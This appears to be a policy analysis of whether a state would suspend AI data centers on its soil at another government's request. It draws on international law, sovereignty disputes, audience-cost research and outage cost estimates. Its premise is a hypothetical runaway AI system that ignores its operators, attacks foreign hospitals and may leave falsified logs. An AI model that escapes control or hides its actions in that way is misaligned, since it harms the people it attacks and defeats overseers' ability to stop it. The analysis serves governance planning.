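A government may accept that an AI system is dangerous and still object to another government telling it what to do about machines on its own soil. In law, this objection rests on sovereignty, a state's right to the final say over its territory. Diplomats also use the word out of habit to dismiss foreign demands that break no rule. A host state that cited sovereignty would usually be right about the law, which allows other states to ask for a suspension and allows the host to refuse.

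### What each side may lawfully do

Article 2(1) of the United Nations (UN) Charter treats all members as sovereign equals, so a request from a superpower has no more legal force than one from a small neighbour. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory, so a requesting state cannot lawfully respond to a refusal by bombing the data centre or threatening to. The Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, but no court has decided whether break-ins by an AI system that no state directs could count as one.

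Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Governments often cite it against other governments, although it restrains the UN itself. It makes an exception for Security Council enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council could in principle declare a runaway AI system a threat to peace and order a suspension, which the host state would have to carry out. But any of the five permanent members could veto the order, including the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI computing capacity.

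The rule against states intervening in one another's affairs comes from customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe it is legally required. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out the rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over something a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, so a request alone does not break the rule.

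Sanctions after a refusal might also be lawful. Nicaragua complained that the United States had stopped its aid, cut the import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention, although it found that some of them undermined a friendship treaty between the two countries. Many governments take a stricter view of economic pressure than the Court did.

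The same judgment holds that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. AI computing is in a similar position because no treaty caps it. A host state that keeps its data centers running violates no commitment, but it may violate another rule if they harm people abroad.

### The duty not to let territory harm others

That rule comes from the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning, although its lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory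 for acts that violate other states' rights.

An AI system that attacks foreign hospitals from a rented data center resembles the minefield in the Corfu Channel case because someone else put it there, the host state controls the site, and foreigners get hurt. However, the Court faulted Albania for failing to publicise the danger and warn the ships, which would have taken almost no effort. It did not have to decide whether Albania should have removed the mines. On a narrow reading of the judgment, a host state would have to alert the countries at risk but could leave the machines on.

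The judgment also protects states that are themselves at fault. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. Britain argued that the matter was extremely urgent and that the culprits might remove the evidence. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it accepted Albania's own failures as an extenuating circumstance. A requesting state would therefore have a weak legal case if it sent agents to switch off the machines. It could plead necessity, a narrow defence for an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril.

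Lawyers call the duty from the Corfu case due diligence. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by independent experts, applies it to cyberspace. Its Rule 6 requires states not to let their territory or infrastructure be used for cyber operations that violate other states' rights and have serious consequences for them. Rule 7 requires them to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts supported the duty unanimously, but governments disagree about whether it is binding. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, treats it as binding but lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that have described it as a voluntary norm. Australia, Estonia, France and the Netherlands are among those that consider it binding. The United States, the largest potential host state, said in 2021 that it had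 not found enough state practice to support a general duty.

Israel explains its position in a statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research institute's database of national positions. It argues that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a state typically controls or oversees the polluter, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private. This argument applies better to data passing through a country's cables than to an AI data center, which is somewhat like a power plant in that it is a large building with a fixed address and an electricity contract.

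Kenny (2023), a researcher at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, objects that due diligence is always part of a specific rule and cannot create duties for every new field. No such rule yet exists for AI systems that escape control. The published tests also tend to assume that a state or a group of people is behind the harmful operation, so it is unclear how they apply to a system acting on nobody's orders.

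### What a government has to know

Even states that accept the duty apply it only to harm they know about. *The responsibility to inspect due diligence in cyberspace*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, distinguishes actual knowledge, which can come from a victim's report, from constructive knowledge, which is what a state should have known. One national position collected by CCDCOE accepts either kind. Singapore asked in 2021 for more clarity about what triggers the duty.

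A host state that receives a disputed suspension request knows that another government believes something, but does not thereby know that it is true. The International Court of Justice held that control of territory does not by itself prove that a state knows what happens there, or shift the burden of proof. But a state that receives a complaint cannot simply plead ignorance, and it may have to say what inquiries it has made. The accusing state, which has no access to the territory, may rely on circumstantial evidence if that evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

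The Court's experts tested what Albania could have known by sending a blacked-out motor ship past a coastal lookout post on a moonless night. Observers saw and heard it clearly. Nobody can observe an AI system in this way, and the company running it may have only falsified logs, so a host state, unlike Albania, could be honestly ignorant of what the system was doing. The judgment also came two and a half years after the explosions, and no court could settle a dispute about a state's knowledge while a system was spreading.

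The host state therefore has good reason to suspend before it has a legal duty to. In the base case, it does better to suspend even if it sees only a one-in-three chance that the warning is true, but a government with that much doubt can hardly be said to know of the danger. If its own technicians found the intrusion that the warning described, refusing to act would be much harder to defend.

A duty that depends on what a government knows also gives it a reason not to investigate. Constructive knowledge, which treats a state as knowing what it should have known, is meant to prevent this, but states that support the duty generally don't accept an obligation to monitor everything on their networks. Under one position on the Cyber Policy Portal, states need only exercise reasonable vigilance.

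Once the duty applies, the host state chooses how to meet it. Estonia, one of the duty's firmest supporters, says that reasonable efforts depend on a state's capacity and the information available to it, according to CCDCOE. A host state could close the suspect account and argue that it had done enough. It would have to go further only if it knew that this had failed and that a broader step was feasible.

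### Whether states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

Some lawyers think international law demands more than this. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm, and on the right to life. Human rights bodies have held that this right obliges states to refrain from killing and to guard against foreseeable threats, even those that are uncertain, come from natural disasters or endanger people in another country. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden therefore conclude that states must assess the risks of AI, pass laws to control them and supervise the companies involved.

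Both steps are open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel's observation that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds in a dispute over pulp mills. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty protecting the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states even if they are not parties to the treaty.

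Even if the whole argument is correct, it establishes only a duty to have a working system of regulation, not a duty to suspend infrastructure in an emergency. The article does not specify what form the system should take, and courts also give governments some freedom to choose their means. Precaution may even count against a broad shutdown, since switching off a data center that hospitals depend on could also lead to deaths.

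An older test fits a suspension request better. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must act if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to identified people's lives. Druzin and colleagues find this too restrictive because they want states to regulate before anyone can prove the danger, but a suspension request concerns a particular system that is supposedly doing harm now. Even so, a court applying *Osman* would again have to decide what the government knew or ought to have known, and the test would be hard to apply to potential victims scattered across the world.

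The argument is more useful when applied to preparation. If states must have laws and supervision that can deal with a runaway system, a government with no legal power to switch one off may be in breach even before another state makes a request. This could apply to the United States, where Colgan and colleagues found that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

### Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples

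Indonesia shows how a government can invoke sovereignty in a shared emergency. In 2007, it had more human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country, with 42 infections and 37 deaths. Scientists feared the virus might start to spread easily between people. Since 1952, national laboratories had sent flu samples free of charge to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), which tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers.

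Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples for much of 2007. Officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking them. Under WHO guidance from 2005, WHO laboratories would not pass samples on without the supplying country's permission. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the resulting vaccines. In a pandemic they might get none, because rich countries had ordered theirs in advance.

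Supari's government argued that it owned the viruses found on its territory, citing the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. The claim became known as "viral sovereignty". The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett attacked it in the Washington Post in 2008 as a danger to the whole world. It is doubtful that the convention's drafters meant to cover deadly viruses. But the international lawyer David Fidler, in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008), found no clear duty to hand over samples in the International Health Regulations, which required states to share information about outbreaks but did not expressly mention the viruses themselves.

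WHO's laboratories lost most of their information about the virus in the country where it was killing the most people. They could no longer reliably check whether Indonesian strains were becoming resistant to drugs, or whether vaccines in development still matched them. Indonesia sent a few samples during the dispute and published genetic data in 2008, but that June Supari also said the government would stop announcing each death as it occurred. Partly through luck, the refusal did no visible harm. No pandemic resulted from the gap in monitoring, and the next pandemic, in 2009, came from a different virus first detected in North America.

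The comparison with a suspension request is imperfect. The dispute lasted years, until a 2011 agreement settled it, while a host state might have only hours. Indonesia also withheld something other countries wanted, whereas a host state would be refusing to stop something they feared. But like a host state, Indonesia had no clear legal duty to cooperate, and it suspected foreigners of profiting from its cooperation. It was also the country most exposed to the virus, which suggests that a government may refuse to cooperate even when its own population is in danger.

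### AI computing as a sovereign capability

A data center that trains or runs advanced AI is a more obvious national asset than a virus. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needed "sovereign AI", meaning AI built on its own data and infrastructure. Nvidia sells AI chips and so had a commercial interest in the idea, but governments were receptive. Britain, for example, set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing does not want to jeopardise.

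One motive for refusing is the fear that foreigners could shut down a state's computing. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court, but European politicians took the episode as a reason to rely less on American technology. A government that has spent billions on computing that foreigners cannot shut down would find it humiliating to suspend that computing at another state's request.

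Some governments may see a request to suspend AI infrastructure as a threat to their security as well as a humiliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that foreign governments may not distinguish between a company's AI and the state's. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program developed by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A government that thinks this way would see its own companies' data centers as part of its defenses, and an American request to suspend them as a request to disarm.

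This symbolic price is part of A, the model's political cost, which also includes voters' reactions. In the base case, suspending is worth only about $7 billion more than it costs, so a symbolic price above that amount would lead the host state to refuse. A price of $20 billion would raise the compliance threshold from 0.30 to 0.40. The price would probably be lower for an ordinary commercial site serving foreign customers than for a national laboratory that the head of government had opened.

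Sovereignty can also be a reason to suspend. An AI system that ignores its operators and the police is exercising power in a state's territory without that state's permission, and a government that values control should want to stop it. Su argues that China's central authority over infrastructure might help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also quoted by The News International, cautions that neither government seems prepared for a loss of control.

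### When sovereignty is the real reason

Sovereignty is a convenient reason to give for refusing, because a government can cite it without accusing the requesting state of lying, revealing its own doubts about the evidence or admitting that it wants the AI system for itself. Albania probably used it as a cover. After Britain swept Albanian waters for mines, Albania protested to the UN about the warships but did not mention the minefield, which would be odd if it had only just learned of the mines. The International Court of Justice thought this was consistent with a government that knew about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret. The court still upheld Albania's complaint about the sweep, so a state's legal claim can be valid even when its motive for making it is disreputable.

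A requesting state can test whether sovereignty is the main objection by changing the form of the request but not its substance. It could ask in private, let the host state issue the order in its own name, and leave the inspection and restart to the host state's engineers. A government that mainly objects to obeying foreigners should find this much easier to accept. If it still refuses and offers no alternative, it probably has another reason, such as the cost or the value of the system. Indonesia did offer to share samples on different terms. Its appeal to sovereignty expressed a real grievance about how others had treated it, and also gave it leverage.

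A state often has several motives for refusing, and its officials may not agree on them. In a former colony, some officials might resent the request itself, while the economics ministry worries about the cost and the army wants to keep the system. Resentment is more likely to decide the outcome when the request is public, comes from a former ruler or invader, or would put foreign inspectors in charge.

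A host state might also worry that complying once would create a duty to comply again. It can largely remove the legal worry by stating that it is acting voluntarily. The International Court of Justice explained in the Nicaragua case that a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it in the belief that the law requires it. Other governments could still notice that the request had worked and send more of their own.

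## Domestic political penalties for obeying a foreign demand

A host state that complies voluntarily may set no legal precedent, but its leader still has to explain at home why the government did what foreigners asked. The domestic political penalty for complying makes up most of A, the political cost in the model. Voters or generals impose this penalty on the leader, not on the country, so A is the national loss that the leader would accept to avoid it. A popular leader just after an election might accept only a very small loss, while one who expects a challenge from within the ruling party might accept one far larger than the $10 billion in the base case.

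### Audience costs

An audience cost is the political penalty that a leader suffers at home for a foreign-policy act, such as backing down. Most research concerns one kind, the penalty for making a public threat and then not carrying it out. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At any point either leader can attack, give way or raise the stakes, and the penalty at home for giving way grows the longer the dispute has been public. This penalty makes threats informative, because a leader who would suffer for an empty threat will hesitate to bluff. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, because their leaders answer to voters.

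*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. In the main experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president said from the start that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead in both versions, but 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49% disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. This 16-point difference is the audience cost. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. Respondents who disapproved cited the president's inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

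### From empty threats to obeyed demands

A leader who suspends a data center at another state's request may never have made a threat. Fearon distinguished the loss from conceding what is at stake, which a leader bears no matter when they concede, from the additional loss from having made threats first. The host-state leader bears the first loss, but Tomz measured the second, so the 16 points are not an estimate of A.

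A leader who has already refused in public and then complies could face criticism for the inconsistency as well as the suspension. This could happen, for example, if a prime minister declares that no foreigner will switch off the country's computers and then orders the suspension two days later. A requesting state therefore has good reason to contact the leader before journalists do.

The stakes also differ from those of a territorial dispute, in which one state gains what the other loses, because a suspension might protect the host state's own population. Voters could see it as an ordinary precaution, especially if it is short. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking survey respondents about a scenario in which their government suspends AI infrastructure at foreign request.

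Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much even in the crises for which Fearon devised the theory. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. No public that had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Voters who did punish a retreat had generally wanted a hard line before the leader threatened anything.

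Defenders reply that audience costs seldom appear in the historical record because leaders who would be punished severely for an empty threat avoid making one. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, used a statistical model to estimate both the costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. They found audience costs in several kinds of regime, with larger ones in democracies, where they could be high enough to make war preferable to a concession. Their estimates assume that the model describes reasonably well how leaders bargain. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, are ambivalent about the theory but find the historical evidence against it unconvincing. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid risky threats, but point out that some threats do fail, and that historians can then see what happens to the leader.

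This dispute matters less for a suspension than it might seem. Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, so a leader who obeys a foreign demand can offend them without having bluffed. If Snyder and Borghard are also right that people judge a policy on its substance, the penalty will depend mainly on whether the public thinks the suspension was necessary.

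### How publics react to foreign pressure

Much of the evidence from outside democracies comes from China. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments there on territorial and maritime disputes. One was hypothetical, and the other reminded respondents of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success. A Chinese leader could therefore denounce a suspension request in general terms, comply, and explain that a short halt would make the country's AI stronger.

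A government that denounced the request but might still grant it would have to keep the denunciation vague, because calling the request an insult to the nation would make it harder to grant a day later. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found through two experiments and a study of a real event that Chinese leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough.

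Foreign pressure can also harden public opinion without government encouragement. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong experimental evidence that threats and attacks can increase a target's resolve, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain this. In 2011, US President Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, despite Beijing's objections. In the five days after the meeting, Chinese people with above-average patriotism were over 11 percentage points more likely to call their country democratic than similar people had been before it.

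Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that criticism from a rival often backfires because leaders can present it as an attack on the nation and win support by defying it. Criticism from friends carries more weight, but friends are more reluctant to offer it. *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), by Terman and Erik Voeten, found this pattern in the reviews in which UN members comment on one another's human rights records. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, and were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties.

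Outside pressure does not always backfire. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz told Americans that foreign countries had criticised the United States over its climate commitments, and found that this increased support for honouring them (*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, 2022). The effect was larger among Democrats than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Gueorguiev found that Chinese internet users were not sensitive to moralistic American rhetoric (*Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*).

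These results do not rule out a backlash in other cases. The United States had joined the Paris climate agreement, so foreign critics could hold it to its own promise, but no state has promised to suspend AI infrastructure on request. The China studies mostly concern territory and national status, which are unusually emotional subjects. A commercial data center may arouse much less feeling, unless a politician makes it a national symbol.

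### Why strong states have trouble getting their way

A powerful state can succeed less often with its demands than a weaker one, even though refusing it is riskier. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a state that yields to one threat gains a reputation for yielding, which invites further demands, and that a strong challenger is best able to make them. The challenger could compensate the target for this loss of reputation or ask for less, but Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the loss and so offer too little.

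Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered about twice as much land elsewhere in return. Finland refused because it feared that more demands would follow. The Soviet Union attacked in November, and Finland gave up more land in the peace of March 1940 than the Soviet Union had originally asked for. Finland's fear was still reasonable, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939 and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer.

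*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collected 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Challengers (the states making the threats) succeeded 36.2% of the time when they spent more on their armed forces than the target, and 59.6% when they spent less. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in only 6 of 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons. The data give little support to Fearon's expectation that democracies' threats would be more effective, since they succeeded 40.0% of the time, against 42.1% for other regimes.

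Sechser presents these as comparisons that do not control for other differences. Strong states may make harsher demands, or make threats over issues that weaker states would not raise because they expect to lose. A suspension request also need not involve force, and the suspension would be temporary. The 41.4% therefore does not predict how often host states would comply, but the worry about reputation applies to them too. If giving way created a 50% chance of one more unjustified demand, and dealing with that demand would cost $20 billion, A would rise by $10 billion and the compliance threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.35. Only unjustified demands should count here, because the host state would want to hear about a second real emergency.

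### Who would object to a suspension

Companies that own or rent the data centers would probably object first. They would lose revenue immediately, they know which officials to call, and they can tell ministers that customers and investors will leave. The suspension protects far more people, but they don't know that they are the ones it protects, so nobody lobbies for them. A company might support the suspension if it feared liability for what its system was doing, or if its own engineers had confirmed the warning.

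The armed forces may rely on the AI infrastructure that the government is asked to suspend, and in some countries they can remove the government. They might accept a suspension that spared military networks. They would be harder to persuade if the request came from a state they were preparing to fight, because obeying it would look like disarming in front of an enemy.

Nationalist rivals care less about the data center than about embarrassing the leader who suspends it at foreign request. Chinese history shows how badly officials can suffer for concessions to foreigners. On 4 May 1919, students marched in Beijing against the Paris peace conference's decision to give Japan the former German rights in Shandong province, and burned the house of Cao Rulin, an official they blamed for earlier concessions to Japan. The government dismissed Cao and two colleagues in June, and its delegates in Paris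 refused to sign the treaty. Such feelings persist. Stanford APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a summary of a talk by Weiss, notes that when the US politician Nancy Pelosi flew to Taiwan in 2022, Chinese social media users called on the army to shoot down her plane.

Regional governments often recruited data centers with tax breaks and cheap land, and would have to explain the idle buildings to local voters. In a federal country, they might also control the utility or the police. But local opinion could favour a shutdown. Most Americans oppose having data centers in their communities, so a governor might gain from closing one, unless opponents could portray the closure as a favour to China.

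Users who lose services would be the largest group of objectors and perhaps the least organised. Someone who cannot work for an afternoon will blame the government only if it admits ordering the halt. Hospitals and banks have more influence and would complain sooner, and the public would take their complaints more seriously.

### Who would punish a leader for ignoring a true warning

Refusing can also end a leader's career. On 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria was ready for war. Israeli officials discounted the warning, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. An official inquiry cleared Meir of direct responsibility for Israel's lack of preparation, but the public remained angry and she resigned in April 1974. Most Israelis did not know about Hussein's warning at the time and would presumably have been angrier if they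 had.

After an AI disaster, victims and opposition parties would ask what the government had known, and officials who had recommended a suspension would have strong reason to tell them. Suppose the leader would suffer a political penalty B for refusing a warning that proved true. If the danger is real, the loss from refusing is then e·H + B, and the compliance threshold becomes 60 / (200 + B). A penalty of $40 billion would lower the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25.

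Leaders may discount the political penalty for a disaster that follows a refusal because it is uncertain and comes later, while the objections to a suspension start at once. Voters encourage them to do so. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The public may also blame someone else. Some Ukrainians were furious when Volodymyr Zelensky told the Washington Post in August 2022 that openly preparing them for an invasion would have cost the economy $7 billion a month, but most still supported him and blamed Russia. A leader who had ignored a warning about an AI system could try to blame the company that built it.

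### How the form of the request changes the penalty

The requesting state decides whether to ask in public and which other states to ask with. These choices affect A, the penalty for complying, and B, the penalty for having ignored a true warning. The figures below are again invented, and the other costs stay at $50 billion.

| Form of the request | A | B | Compliance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
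| Base case | $10bn | 0 | 0.30 |
| Secret | $2bn | 0 | 0.26 |
| Public, from an ally | $15bn | $40bn | 0.27 |
| Public, from a rival | $40bn | $20bn | 0.41 |
| Public and joint, with friends of the host state among the senders | $10bn | $60bn | 0.23 |

Secrecy can reduce the domestic political penalty for complying. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. President John F. Kennedy agreed on condition that the deal stay secret, and so avoided appearing to give in. Khrushchev could publicly cite Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba as a return for withdrawing from the island, but not the removal of the missiles from Turkey. His handling of the crisis was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him in 1964.

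If requests work like threats, a state loses little credibility by making them in private. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, an experiment with 1,203 Americans, found that both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and that public threats were only slightly more effective. But large emergencies are harder to keep quiet. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that US presidents tend to avoid publicity when the strategic stakes are modest, which suggests that they would be more tempted to go public with a request to halt a whole country's AI computing. Too many people would know about such a halt to keep it secret anyway.

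Secrecy also protects a leader who refuses, because nobody can later prove that a warning arrived. But a secret may leak. If a leader exposed as having secretly obeyed a rival would face a $40 billion penalty, a one-in-four chance of a leak would raise the expected value of A to $11.5 billion, slightly more than in the base case.

Obeying an ally's public warning is embarrassing for a leader, but having ignored it is more so. Obeying a rival's warning is more embarrassing than ignoring it, because domestic opponents can call compliance surrender and many voters would forgive a leader for disbelieving an enemy. Public anger in the requesting state probably doesn't help secure compliance. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes a 2022 experiment in 11 countries in which displays of Chinese popular outrage seemed counterproductive.

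A joint request can lower the domestic political penalty for complying because the leader appears to be joining an international effort instead of obeying one foreign power. In a 2015 survey experiment reported in *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston tested ways for Chinese leaders to justify backing down in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Accepting UN mediation made a retreat more acceptable, as did citing China's peaceful identity or the harm conflict would do to its development. Backing down in the face of American military threats did not make it more acceptable. But a joint request to China from Japan and several former colonial powers could increase the penalty by recalling the humiliations that Chinese schoolchildren learn about.

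The penalty is probably lowest when the leader can truthfully present the suspension as the government's own decision. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment in which audience costs fell sharply when a president could point to new information. They also note that the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft. A host state's technicians could provide such information by finding the intrusion themselves. The leader could then announce that the country's own engineers had discovered a fault and that the government had ordered a halt, without mentioning that another state had told the engineers where to look.

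The requesting state would also have to keep quiet, which its leader may find difficult after helping to avert a disaster. A false account, such as describing the shutdown as routine maintenance, is riskier than an incomplete one. Customers who did not know the system was dangerous might restart copies elsewhere. If the truth came out, the leader who agreed to the shutdown would be accused of both obeying foreigners and lying about it.

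## The economic cost of switching off data centers

Suspending AI infrastructure would have an economic cost even if nobody at home punished the leader for complying with a foreign request. In the model, this cost is C, which is $20 billion in the base case. It covers the work that firms and public services cannot do while the data centers are off, the effort of restarting them, and customers lost for good. Falling behind rivals that keep their data centers running is a separate cost, R.

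### How to estimate the loss

An estimate can start from the country's daily output. Multiply that by the share of output that depends on the suspended computing, by the fraction of this work that people can neither move to other machines nor do by hand, and by the number of days. Then add the cost of a slow restart and of damaged confidence:

C = (daily output × dependent share × irreplaceable fraction × days) + restart + lost confidence

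A $4 trillion economy, roughly the size of Britain's or Japan's, produces about $11 billion a day. If suspending every large data center affected 40% of output, and firms found another way to do half of the affected work, output would fall by 20%, or $2.2 billion a day. A nine-day suspension would then cost about $20 billion, plus any restart costs. If the suspension covered a single facility and reduced output by only 2%, nine days would cost about $2 billion.

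If the narrow suspension costs $2 billion and works as well as the broad one, the compliance threshold drops from 0.30 to 0.21. If it is only half as effective, e falls to 0.05 and the threshold rises to 0.42, which makes the narrow suspension harder to justify than the broad one even though it costs a tenth as much.

A slow restart can change the decision. If output recovered at a steady rate over nine more days, the host state would lose another $10 billion. That would raise the threshold to 0.35, just above the base-case credence of 0.33, so the state would refuse. But factories can work overtime and shoppers can postpone purchases. If firms later made up half of the $30 billion, C would be $15 billion.

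The cost of damaged confidence is harder to estimate. If foreign customers spend $10 billion a year in the host state's data centers and a tenth of that business leaves for three years, that adds $3 billion to the cost. Most of the loss falls on the people who use the computing, and less of it comes from idle equipment. Equipment worth $100 billion that lasts five years loses about $55 million of its value each day, or about half a billion dollars in nine days.

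The dependent share is the least certain number in the estimate. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If AI still adds so little, losing it for nine days should cost most economies closer to 2% of output than 20%. But a sudden loss can reduce output by more than the gradual gain raised it, because a firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work cannot rehire them immediately. Cutting power to a data center would also stop any non-AI computing there, such as bank databases.

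### What past outages cost

No country has switched off all its large data centers, so the best available figures come from accidents. Two of the estimates below are by Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures. It has good data on outages, but also a commercial reason to make them look expensive. The first appeared in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), and Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports the second. The South Korean figures come from a state audit that Financial News' *BAI* (2026) summarises.

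| Event | Duration | What stopped | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Several days | Computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and shops | $5.4bn for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| Fire at South Korea's government data center, 26 September 2025 | 95 days until the last system was back | 709 government systems, including those for post, identity cards and procurement | 59.7bn or 107bn won, depending on how one values the equipment (the agency that runs the center); 351.1bn won, about $250m (a study for the auditors) |
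| Amazon cloud failure, 20 October 2025 | About 10 hours, in two phases | Snapchat, Roblox, Coinbase, Venmo and many others | $500m to $650m for US companies (Parametrix) |
| Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, 1 March 2026 | At least 10 days | Banking, payments and deliveries | No public estimate |

These sums are small next to the base case. The United States produces more than $80 billion a day, so the CrowdStrike loss was about 7% of one day's output and the Amazon loss less than 1%. The highest South Korean estimate is about 5% of a day's output there. The broad suspension in the worked example costs 1.8 days of output, proportionally at least 25 times as much as any of these losses. Even the narrow suspension would cost 18% of a day's output, a larger share than any of the three. The estimates are incomplete because Parametrix counted only direct losses and, for CrowdStrike,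 only those of the largest companies. But smaller firms' losses would have to be enormous to close the gap.

The CrowdStrike losses were also uneven. Healthcare and banking companies bore 57% of them, although they earn only 20% of the group's revenue. Six airlines lost about $860 million. One of them, Delta, cancelled about 7,000 flights, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*. All 130 manufacturers together lost $36 million. A host state that could keep hospitals, banks and airports running during a suspension might therefore avoid most of the damage.

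Even after an outage, estimates of its cost can vary widely. The Amazon failure began when two automated systems tried to update the same data at the same time, according to Actuarial Review. CyberCube, a risk analytics company, put the insurance losses at between $38 million and $581 million. CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports CyberCube's estimate that the failure affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all. Officials who had to estimate the cost of a suspension beforehand, within hours, would be less accurate.

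### How long a restart takes

South Korea's fire is the closest of these cases to a planned suspension, because operators switched off most of the systems on purpose. The fire began at about 8.15 in the evening, when a battery ignited during work to move it. Staff shut down every system in the building between 2.50 and 6.20 the next morning, according to *Directions for AI Government Infrastructure Governance and Innovation* (South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, 2026). By an early official count, the fire destroyed 96 systems and operators shut down another 551 as a precaution (MLex, *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire*, 2025).

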